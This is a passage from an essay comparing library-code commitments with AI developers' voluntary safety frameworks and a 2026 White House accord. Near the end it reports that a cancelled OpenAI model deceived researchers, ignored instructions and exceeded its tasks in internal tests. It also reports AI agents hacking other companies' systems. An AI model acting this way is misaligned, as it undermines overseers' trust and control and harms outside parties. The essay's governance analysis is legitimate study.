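The next important ruling may come from the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In August 2025 a trial judge ruled for Penguin Random House in a challenge to Florida's school-book law. Jensen (2025) reports in *The Blueprint of Censorship In 2026 Is Florida, Right Now* that the state's appeal relies heavily on the Llano decision. In a separate case, Law360 reported in *11th Circ. Urged To Undo School's Ban On Penguins Book* that authors have asked the same court to overturn a Florida school's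 ban on a children's book about two male penguins.

In October 2026 the Eleventh Circuit decided that lawyers may question school board members under oath about removing library books. Waagmeester (2026) explains in *School board members can be deposed for removing library books* that the court regarded the removals as administrative rather than legislative acts. The ruling is about evidence, but questioning members would have little purpose if the board's motive could never matter.

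### How Illinois attached money to the code

In June 2023 Illinois gave the Library Bill of Rights a legal role that no court had given it. Public Act 103-0100, in force since January 2024, requires libraries to have a policy against book bans to qualify for state library grants.

1. A library that wants a state grant adopts the Library Bill of Rights. The act singles out the principle that nobody should remove materials because of partisan or doctrinal disapproval.
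2. A library that does not want the Association's text may instead write its own statement prohibiting the practice of banning books or other materials.
3. The State Librarian, who in Illinois is the elected Secretary of State, administers the grants and checks that applicants have one or the other.
4. A library with neither is ineligible for the money. The grants had come to more than $62 million a year shortly before the law passed.

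The act only partly specifies what happens after a breach. A library must have a policy to get the grant, but the act sets up no procedure for investigating whether the library follows it. The act also doesn't define "banning" or give patrons a right to sue. Rose Beushausen lost her display in 1994 in Mokena, Illinois, where the library would now need a suitable policy to qualify for a grant. Under today's law, she could have complained to an official, but she would still have had no way to make the library put the exhibit back. If the library had chosen to write its own statement about books, that statement might not have covered display windows.

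The size of the grant matters too. The basic state grant for school libraries is less than a dollar per pupil, and some districts reportedly gave it up to keep control of their own policies. A public library that depends on state aid has more to lose. The federal filtering condition was also easier to check, because an inspector can see whether a computer has a filter. Adopting a paragraph about partisan disapproval requires almost no change from a library until someone objects to a book.

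### States that wrote the duties themselves

Other states have turned similar principles into direct duties, usually in laws called freedom-to-read acts. Maryland's 2024 act closely follows Articles I and II. Under the act, libraries should not exclude material because of its creator's origin, background or views, and must not remove material because of partisan, ideological or religious disapproval. The act also bars employers from punishing staff who follow these standards.

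New Jersey's act, signed in December 2024, requires school and library boards to adopt policies on choosing books and handling complaints about them. It also protects librarians who act in good faith from civil and criminal liability. California's act, also from 2024, requires public libraries to publish a policy on their collections and bars them from disciplining an employee who refuses to remove a book before the library has reviewed it.

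The staff protections address a problem that neither the code nor a licensing system could solve. In states that have enacted them, a librarian whose employer wants a book removed can now cite a statute. In California, an employer could not lawfully dismiss someone in Baker's position for refusing to remove a book before it had been reviewed. A later legislature can repeal these protections.

The aspirational text clearly supplied some of the wording of these laws. Maryland's legislators could reuse whole phrases that librarians had used for decades, and Illinois named the document itself. If the code had promised only what the First Amendment requires, legislators would have had much less to borrow, especially after the Llano decision. This is the best evidence against the view that promises beyond the law are empty.

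The political impulse for the acts, however, came from a rise in demands to censor library books. The Association counted 1,269 such demands in 2022, nearly double the previous year's number, and the acts followed soon afterwards. The code had existed since 1939 without prompting a wave of such laws. Legislators also left out some of what Wiegand had criticised. New Jersey's act lets schools restrict material that is developmentally inappropriate for an age group, a kind of restriction the library code opposes.

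Texas has also had such a rule. FIRE reports that state law directs libraries to "make available the widest diversity of views", including unorthodox and unpopular ones, and says that the rule derives from the Library Bill of Rights. The phrase is closer to *The Freedom to Read*, the Association's 1953 statement, whose first proposition opens with nearly the same words. The rule did not help the Llano patrons, whose suit rested on the federal Constitution. Duncan's opinion instead cited the Texas statutes that put the county librarian under the commissioners' supervision. Copying an aspiration into state law achieves little if nobody has the power or the will to enforce it. The same problem arises for AI laws that adopt companies' own safety frameworks.

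### Laws against the Association

Some states have moved in the opposite direction. *The Culture War, the Library Bill of Rights*, a 2024 HxLibraries essay that criticises the code's position on children, lists Montana, Texas, Missouri, Georgia, Florida, South Carolina and Wyoming among the states where governments, library bodies or individual libraries had broken with the Association over the previous year. Louisiana's House Bill 777 would have made it a crime to spend public money on membership of the Association or attendance at its events, punishable by up to two years in prison, possibly with hard labour.

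According to a Washington Post count from early 2024, also cited in the essay, legislators in 22 states had proposed 57 bills that year to protect libraries or librarians, and two had become law. Legislators in at least 27 states were considering 100 bills to restrict books or penalise librarians, and three had passed. Albanese (2026) reported in *The Queue* in November that Arkansas had approved controversial new library rules.

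HxLibraries quotes Wiegand's 1996 passage on minors at length to show that the code overstates children's legal rights. Her criticism gave the Association's opponents a respectable argument. A more cautious Article V might have denied them that argument, but it probably would not have prevented the break with the Association. According to the essay, state authorities also objected to, among other things, a tweet in which the Association's president called herself a "Marxist lesbian" and advice to libraries on keeping a Christian publisher's events out of their meeting rooms. Leaving the Association does not by itself repeal the code where a local board has adopted it.

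## What the AI commitments promise, and to whom

Baldwin and Wiegand read the library code clause by clause and asked what each clause required anyone to do. The AI companies' safety frameworks need the same reading, because much in them depends on words like "sufficiently" and on who decides what those words mean.

The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) calls the basic promise in these frameworks an if-then commitment, because a dangerous capability triggers a set of protections. In 2024 people mostly discussed these as voluntary commitments by companies, but the essay presents them as useful to other actors too, with other means of enforcement. A legislature could write the same commitment into a statute, much as Maryland did with parts of the library code.

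*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared three early company policies and found that they included conditions for halting development if the developer's protections were inadequate. All three companies also said they intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties, which is much weaker than agreeing to it.

### One clause and the six questions

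OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has an if-then clause on biological and chemical weapons. In the April 2025 version, a model has "High" capability in this area if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is someone with a basic technical background in a relevant field, and the baseline is what that person could do with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI promised not to deploy such a model until it had safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

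OpenAI makes this promise about its own product, so the company can keep it. The recipient is harder to identify. The clause protects the possible victims of an attack, few of whom will ever read the framework or sign a contract with the company.

The clause's threshold is fairly concrete, but the promised response is much less so. Testers can give novices a task with and without the model and compare how far they get, though somebody still has to decide how much help is "meaningful". Nobody can tell from the wording alone when safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. An outsider might therefore be able to show that a model had crossed the threshold but not that OpenAI had broken its promise.

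OpenAI judges both halves itself. A group of employees, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The company's leaders then decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. In July 2025 OpenAI used this discretion cautiously, treating a new product, ChatGPT agent, as having High capability in biology although it had no definitive evidence. Less cautious leaders could have waited for the evidence.

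OpenAI can also rewrite the clause. The April 2025 version of the framework replaced one from December 2023 and, among other changes, removed persuasion from the list of tracked capabilities. Employees can report a suspected violation through an internal procedure. An outsider can write to the company or to a newspaper, but the framework doesn't require anyone to investigate or reply.

The framework sets no penalty for a breach. The Federation of American Scientists makes the general point that, officially, only reputation and public scrutiny push companies to follow through on voluntary standards. (Some states now require large developers to follow what they publish, which changes the answer for those companies.)

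When the Mokena library took down Rose Beushausen's exhibit in 1994, she could at least ask a separate organization what the library code meant. OpenAI, by contrast, wrote its clause, interprets it and is the only party that has to follow it.

### The other documents

The main frameworks and joint pledges give broadly similar answers to the first four questions.

| Document | What the company promises | How precisely | Who judges | Who can change it |
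| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Safeguards before deployment at High capability, and during development at Critical | Thresholds described in words; safeguards must be sufficient | Internal advisory group, then company leaders, with board oversight | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.0, February 2026) | Regular risk reports, public safety goals, delay in some conditions | Reports are easy to check; the conditions for delay are not | Anthropic, with outside review of some reports | Anthropic |
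| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Protections when a model reaches a "critical capability level" | Levels described in words | Internal governance bodies | Google DeepMind |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | No release at high risk; a stop to development at critical risk | Critical risk depends on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | Meta | Meta |
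| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Rates of harmful answers below stated limits | Numerical, on tests xAI selects | xAI | xAI |
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | To publish a framework and hold back models whose risks stay above its thresholds | Left to each company's framework | Mainly each company | Each company, for its own thresholds |
| Joint Commitment (September 2026) | Four layers of controls and audits | No capability thresholds in the four steps | Internal team, external auditor, board committee | Each company, for its own controls |

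The documents hardly differ on complaints and breaches. None of them gives outsiders a right to a ruling when they think a company has broken a commitment, or requires the company to compensate anyone.

A joint pledge can be quite exact when its drafters want it to be. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), in the September text for a second group of companies, commits the signatories to mark audio and visual content made with their systems and to develop tools for checking whether a particular piece came from those systems. The text exempts material that people can readily recognize as artificial, such as the default voices of AI assistants. Outsiders could test compliance with much of this. But the promise covers only systems introduced after a company has developed its watermarking system, so each company largely decided when its obligation began.

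Tech Policy Press' *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* welcomed the White House commitments but criticized them for being vague or incomplete on accountability, enforcement and timelines, and for giving civil society no part in oversight. The companies had agreed to keep the commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The drafters evidently saw the pledge as temporary, though the text set no deadline for the regulations.

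### The discretion the companies kept

The Seoul commitments contain what looks like the firmest promise in any joint pledge, that a company will not develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risks below its thresholds. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, summarizes the text as three outcomes that companies are expected to achieve. Each company decides how to achieve them and, as Nordot reported at the time, sets its own risk thresholds. A company can therefore raise a threshold it finds inconvenient and still comply with the wording of the commitments.

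A threshold that a developer sets for itself can be precise. In August 2025 xAI committed to deploying its systems only if they answered fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted queries, on subjects such as biological weapons. Anyone given the queries and the model could check that figure. But xAI picks the queries, and a user can ask more than once. The threshold makes it easier to catch the company breaking its rule, but gives little help in judging whether the rule is strict enough.

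Meta's February 2025 framework calls for stopping development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome and Meta cannot reduce the risk. Stopping development is a severe consequence, but the condition for it is hard to meet. If a rival's model or a determined team of experts could do the same damage, Meta could argue that its own model did not uniquely enable it.

Companies also assess their own compliance. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a paper on a personal page, objects that they essentially report to their own internal bodies. Its example is Google DeepMind, whose AGI Safety Council reviews how the company carries out its framework. There is a practical case for self-assessment, since the people who trained a model know most about it and outsiders need the company's permission to test it properly. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by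 ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, accepts that most of the deep technical expertise is inside the companies. It argues that they should therefore be consulted but should not write the rules, because they would profit from weak ones.

The right to revise is easier to defend. Developers wrote the first frameworks before good tests existed for most of the dangerous capabilities, and METR noted that the policies may change as developers understand the risks better. A company that could never correct a bad threshold would probably write a vaguer one. The problem is that a company learns most about how burdensome a rule is when the rule is about to delay a product. A library board can also drop its code when a dispute arises, but it usually has to vote in public.

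An April 2025 provision of OpenAI's framework also says that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic had reserved a similar right in October 2024, writing that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protections. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

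The reasoning behind these clauses is about how much risk each company adds. If one company has already released a model that helps people make weapons, a second company's safeguards may prevent very little, while the delay loses it customers and influence. This argument is sound enough for a single decision but works badly as a general policy. Suppose three companies all have such a clause and the least careful of them releases a dangerous model. The second company relaxes its safeguards because the danger is already there, and the third, with two examples to point to, does the same. Each of these two could truthfully say it added little risk, but the public now faces three poorly protected models instead of one.

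I expect the requirement for public acknowledgement to do the most good in OpenAI's clause, because outsiders can check whether the company has met it. The company itself judges whether the other conditions hold.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into levels of danger and set required protections for each level. The company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build them before it could meet the requirements. Later versions were more specific. Under the policy in force in 2025, if Anthropic could not adequately secure a model even with interim measures, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It would also pause training of any comparable or stronger model until the required security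 was in place.

Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the general promise to stop even if competitors did not. Anthropic instead promised to delay development if it judged both that it was leading the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, publish safety goals and grade its own progress towards them, and report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

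Anthropic gave several reasons. If one developer paused while others carried on, it argued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Tests had also proved less decisive than the company had hoped in 2023, so months could pass in which nobody could show either that a model was dangerous or that it was safe. Governments had moved slowly. Anthropic also thought that no company might be able to carry out some of the old policy's strongest security measures without government help.

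Critics answered that competition was exactly the pressure the old promise should have withstood. A commitment to pause constrains a company only when it cannot meet its own requirements. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told *Time* magazine that he welcomed the emphasis on transparency but worried that, without firm thresholds, danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. ARI complains more broadly that developers have backslid on their commitments over the past year.

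The change in wording adds a second condition for a pause. The old policy required Anthropic to pause if it found that the protections were inadequate. Under version 3.0, it must also conclude that it is ahead, which depends on rivals' unreleased models that it cannot examine. In a close race, several companies could each sincerely believe that another was ahead.

Still, the old promise was never as firm as its wording suggested, because Anthropic could always revise it, and did. Anthropic is arguably more candid in the new policy, which separates what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. This is similar to Wiegand's proposal to split the library code in two, but her first document would have listed duties that courts already enforced, while no court enforces either part of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic also moved a demanding promise from the part that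 governs its own conduct to its recommendations for the whole industry.

### Four steps signed at the White House

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, of September 29, 2026, is much shorter than any company framework. The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, xAI's founder, Elon Musk, and President Trump. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reproduces most of its wording. Each company is to take four steps:

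1. Set up "robust internal controls" to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The controls should cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack into systems.
2. Give an internal team the power to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended".
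4. Designate an independent committee of the board of directors to oversee the work and receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The signers accepted that each must develop its technology safely, and they wanted to earn the trust of "customers and the public". So the document, unlike the OpenAI clause, names the people it is meant to reassure. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a September poll in which 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society.

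The third step is the most substantial, but it depends on the phrase "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. An auditor could find that weak controls worked as designed, and the company would have kept its promise. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out that the pact names no auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, wrote of a giant loophole in the deal and asked who audits the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair because the third step lets a company choose its own audit partner.

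Trump made larger claims for the document than its text supports. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) quotes his two best-known descriptions in its headline, "morally binding" and "It's almost like a constitution". According to The Straits Times, he also called it "a form of protection". A constitution protects people because officials who ignore it can lose in court. Wiegand's objection to the title "Bill of Rights" applies more strongly here, since librarians chose their title in 1939 for a document about other people's freedom to read, while a president was describing companies' promise to supervise themselves.

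Trump also told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026), but none of the four steps gives one company any role in checking another. He also suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise" (NPR, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026) and an official to oversee the agreement. The committee could act as the outside judge that the text lacks if it had access to the audit reports, but Trump did not specify who would sit on it.

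### Londoño and Wheeler on the Joint Commitment

Two Washington policy analysts judged the accord differently within a week of each other. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission who writes for the Brookings Institution, objected that it lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026), of the Cato Institute, which generally favours limited government, called it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

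Neither man is simply for or against regulation. The Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño* presents his earlier criticism of the administration's voluntary, unpublished framework for testing AI models, which he thought would reassure nobody. He complained that the White House had overlooked the question of what the framework was meant to achieve. So he does not approve of an arrangement merely because it is voluntary. The Joint Commitment at least has a public text and states its purpose, which may partly explain his warmer response.

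Wheeler's objection is about who holds power. In *The empty national AI policy framework*, an earlier essay about a different document, Wheeler wrote that "Power does not regulate itself" and asked whether the companies or democratic institutions would write the rules. On that view, better drafting of the four steps would not help much, because even a strict standard would still belong to the companies, which could relax it.

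They differ mainly over whether the accord is a step toward law. The signers wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. If Congress did so, some useful parts would already be in place, such as internal teams and a board committee that received audit reports. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor quoted by NPR, thought the accord was meant to balance regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including innovation in safety.

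But Trump promised on the same day that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails". Duball described the pact as a stopgap in the absence of federal legislation that the president continued to oppose. It is also unclear what the companies would accept. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared recent statements by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found "a variety of proposals without clear rules".

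Trump argued for self-policing on the practical ground that the models are very complex and hard for outsiders to "get into". This argument has some merit, but it supports giving outside examiners more access and expertise, not letting the companies decide how thoroughly others examine them. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the risks.

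Wheeler's reading fits the signed text better, because "operating as intended" lets the companies set the standard. Londoño's more hopeful reading depends on what governments and companies do next. NPR also noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had previously promised them, so the accord may have changed little at first.

### Where the library comparison fails

The First Amendment binds public libraries whether or not they adopt the Library Bill of Rights. When Loudoun County dropped the document, the plaintiffs still won. An AI developer that withdraws its framework faces no comparable rule about how dangerous a model may be. General law on negligence or deception still applies, but no long-standing law has covered much of what the frameworks address, such as how to test a model before release. A voluntary promise therefore matters more in AI than in libraries,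 because fewer legal protections may remain if a company abandons it.

Developers, unlike the American Library Association, control what their promises cover, including the models, the tests and the release dates. The Association truthfully told Beushausen that it had no authority over the organization concerned. Developers cannot use that defense, so they are easier to hold responsible for a failure.

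The library code is meant to serve patrons, who can complain to the board, vote in local elections or go to another library if they are disappointed. Many of the people at risk from a frontier model have no such connection with its developer. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed cases in which their AI agents hacked into other companies' systems. Those companies had not necessarily bought anything from the developer. The possible victims of a biological attack have even less connection with it. Customers may be content with a model that endangers strangers, so market pressure is a weaker check on AI companies than it would be if buyers bore most of the risk.

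The comparison with lawyers fails for a different reason. A state can take away a lawyer's licence, but AI developers are companies, and their engineers need no licence. Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, proposes that engineers should need a licence to build commercial AI products, and that the profession should develop technical and ethical standards and police itself. She hopes this would shift control over the design of AI systems from companies to engineers. Licensing might give an engineer firmer grounds for refusing an order than the librarian had when a mayor asked for the removal of Madonna's book. But executives and boards decide when to release a model, and disciplining engineers would not constrain them unless the company needed a licensed engineer's consent to the release.

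## Whether companies keep promises that carry no penalty

Sooner or later, a company that has made a safety promise will find it expensive to keep. Suppose the company decides purely on cost. It will keep the promise if

C ≤ p × (R + F)

Here C is the cost of keeping the promise, such as the sales lost to a delay, and p is the chance that outsiders notice a breach. R is what the company would then lose in reputation, staff and customers, and F is any legal penalty, which is zero for a voluntary commitment.

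The figures in this table are invented.

| Situation | C | p | R | F | p × (R + F) | Does the company keep the promise? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | 40 | 0.5 | 60 | 0 | 30 | No |
| Small penalty | 40 | 0.5 | 60 | 20 | 40 | Yes, just |
| No penalty, closer monitoring | 40 | 0.7 | 60 | 0 | 42 | Yes |
| Small penalty, after a rival's release | 60 | 0.5 | 60 | 20 | 40 | No |
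| Large penalty, after a rival's release | 60 | 0.5 | 60 | 60 | 60 | Yes, just |

In the first row, the company expects to lose 30 by breaking its promise and 40 by keeping it, so it breaks the promise. A penalty of 20 is just enough to change that. When a rival releases a comparable model, each week of delay loses more customers, so C rises from 40 to 60 and the penalty would have to rise to 60. The rival's release may also reduce R, because customers and journalists tend to blame the second company less than the first.

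Closer monitoring can replace a penalty only up to a point. Even if every breach is detected (p = 1), a company that thinks only of cost will break a penalty-free promise when keeping it costs more than the company's reputation is worth.

The condition doesn't account for the fact that some executives believe in their promises and would keep them at a loss, or that a company may have given a safety team or a board committee enough power to stop a release that the sales department wants. Vague wording makes p smaller than it looks, since outsiders have to notice what the company did and then show that it broke the promise. A company can also rewrite a promise, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, which probably does the company less harm than getting caught breaking it.

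### Scores for the White House commitments

The most detailed check on AI companies' promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scores all 16 companies that had signed the 2023 White House commitments by July 2024. The paper divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. For the promise to empower "trust and safety teams", for example, a company had to name such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act.

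Two of the researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 75.6 percent of the 480 scores. The whole group settled the rest. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments were often worded too vaguely to show what would count as keeping them.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic (80.0), Google (76.7) and Microsoft (73.3). Amazon and Meta both scored 66.7 percent. Nine others scored between 36.7 and 53.3 percent, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored 13.3 percent.

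The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. The companies averaged 17 percent here, and eleven scored zero. (One passage in the paper gives the average as 22.9 percent, but only 17 fits the company scores it reports.) Only Anthropic said it had a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. Companies also scored poorly, at 34.4 percent, on rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

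By contrast, every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, which also advertises them. The commitment to mark AI-generated audio and images had the highest average, 92.2 percent, but half of the companies made no models that generate audio or images. The other eight averaged 83.9 percent.

These results roughly fit the cost condition. Companies did well where keeping the promise cost little or helped sales, and badly where it was expensive and outsiders could not see the result. But a zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, which does not establish a breach. Only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish reports. A company with excellent security that said nothing about it would have scored zero, and companies have decent reasons to say little about security. Still, at least one company met each of the three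 indicators on model weights, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

High scores are also hard to interpret, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without the commitments. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69.0 percent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 44.6 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fit the first group's existing business practices better. If so, OpenAI's 83.3 percent may mostly reflect things it would have done anyway. The scoring was also generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse.

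### The Seoul deadline and Google's late report

A missed deadline is easier to judge. Under the Seoul commitments, companies had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their safety frameworks. About ten of the original sixteen met the deadline, several in the last two weeks. Those that missed it included Mistral AI, the leading French developer, which is based in Paris.

One of the ten, xAI, published only a draft and said a revised version would follow within three months. The final framework did not come out until August. Critics noticed the missed date at once, but the only consequence for the company appears to have been some unfavourable articles.

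On March 25, 2025, a few weeks after the summit, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, available to the public without a safety report, although it had promised the White House in 2023 to report on the safety tests behind every significant new release. It published a short report about three weeks later. Google said that the March release was experimental, so the usual documents could wait for the full launch. In August, sixty British parliamentarians published an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments.

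In both cases p was close to 1, because anyone could see that a document was missing. Writing it presumably cost little for companies of this size. Since they were late anyway, R must have been very small too. Closer monitoring would not have helped much, although both companies eventually published, and they might not have if nobody had been watching.

### OpenAI's delays in 2026

The best evidence that companies keep such promises comes from OpenAI. In August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would test the model more widely and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI took these steps without proof that Astra had reached the critical level.

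Competition should have made the delay harder. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had insisted only days earlier that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, and both companies were preparing to go public. OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra in September, after a short delay.

Later that month OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra altogether. It had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to work much better without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), drawing on a *Wall Street Journal* report, says that in internal tests the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026), citing *The New York Times*, also reports that the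 model had not met the company's safety standards.

No law required OpenAI to shelve the model, and outsiders might never have learned of the test results. A company that considered only the chance of getting caught might well have released the model. OpenAI's decision suggests that conviction or internal governance, which the cost condition leaves out, had some effect.

But commercial reasons supported the same decision. Few customers want an agent that opens applications without permission or lies about its work, and a company about to sell shares has more to lose from a scandal. OpenAI had also released three other models that month, so it still had new products to sell. A harder test would be a model that customers love and that endangers only strangers, for example by helping a few users make a pathogen. Nobody outside the companies knows how often they have had to decide whether to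 release such a model, because a company that ignores a bad test result has no reason to announce it.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

OpenAI judged for itself that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed. In 2026, Anthropic let outsiders check one of its verdicts, and they reached a somewhat different conclusion.

The verdict concerned AI that speeds up AI research. If models take over much of the work of improving models, their abilities could improve faster than the safeguards. Anthropic therefore set an early warning threshold, which SiliconANGLE quotes as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it had not reached the threshold, though it was less confident of this than before.

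Some of that doubt did not reach the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the published report with a private version that Anthropic gave to METR. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made research much faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

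METR also made its own estimate, which Bot Mutiny describes in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing power and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

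The estimate is uncertain. Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, AI alone would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.8, so the verdict could depend on whether the other causes of the acceleration count.

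METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models.

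The numerical threshold was little help in deciding whether the line had been crossed, even though it was more precise than the vague promises people complain about. The evidence was compatible with values well below two and well above it, so somebody had to decide which side to report. A company has a reason to round 1.97 down if crossing the line would bring extra work or delay. I do not think Anthropic acted in bad faith, since it gave METR the less flattering version of its report. But readers of the public version could not have known how close the call was.

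In May, METR (2026) had already found that the same section of Anthropic's previous report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey about how people used the models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions.

Anthropic had power over what its reviewers could publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their October review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing and prompted only minor changes. The terms for the November assessment were better in one respect, because METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the redactions mattered. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)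 states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster.

That is a respectable reason, especially for anyone worried about a race, but it means the public has to trust METR instead of checking the evidence. Anthropic did not pay METR for the assessment, apart from giving it free use of Anthropic's models, but METR would need the company's permission to do another.

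Sometimes even the developer does not notice a failure. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the 186-page document, highlights an eleven-month gap in the coverage of one of Anthropic's classifiers, which are programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and disclosed it voluntarily. If a company can miss such a problem for most of a year, an outsider is very unlikely to catch it.

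The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*) expects companies that cross a threshold in some harmless way to change the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. He does not think the thresholds are worthless, because he also expects companies to act when a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He would still like companies to honour thresholds in the harmless cases. I agree, because only those cases let outsiders learn at little risk whether a company treats its thresholds as binding.

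### Pollution under Responsible Care

AI companies have made these promises for only about three years. The chemical industry has made similar promises for much longer, and one of the most careful studies of voluntary rules is about that industry.

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that required every member to adopt ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government see as unsafe, untrustworthy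 or lacking in self-control.

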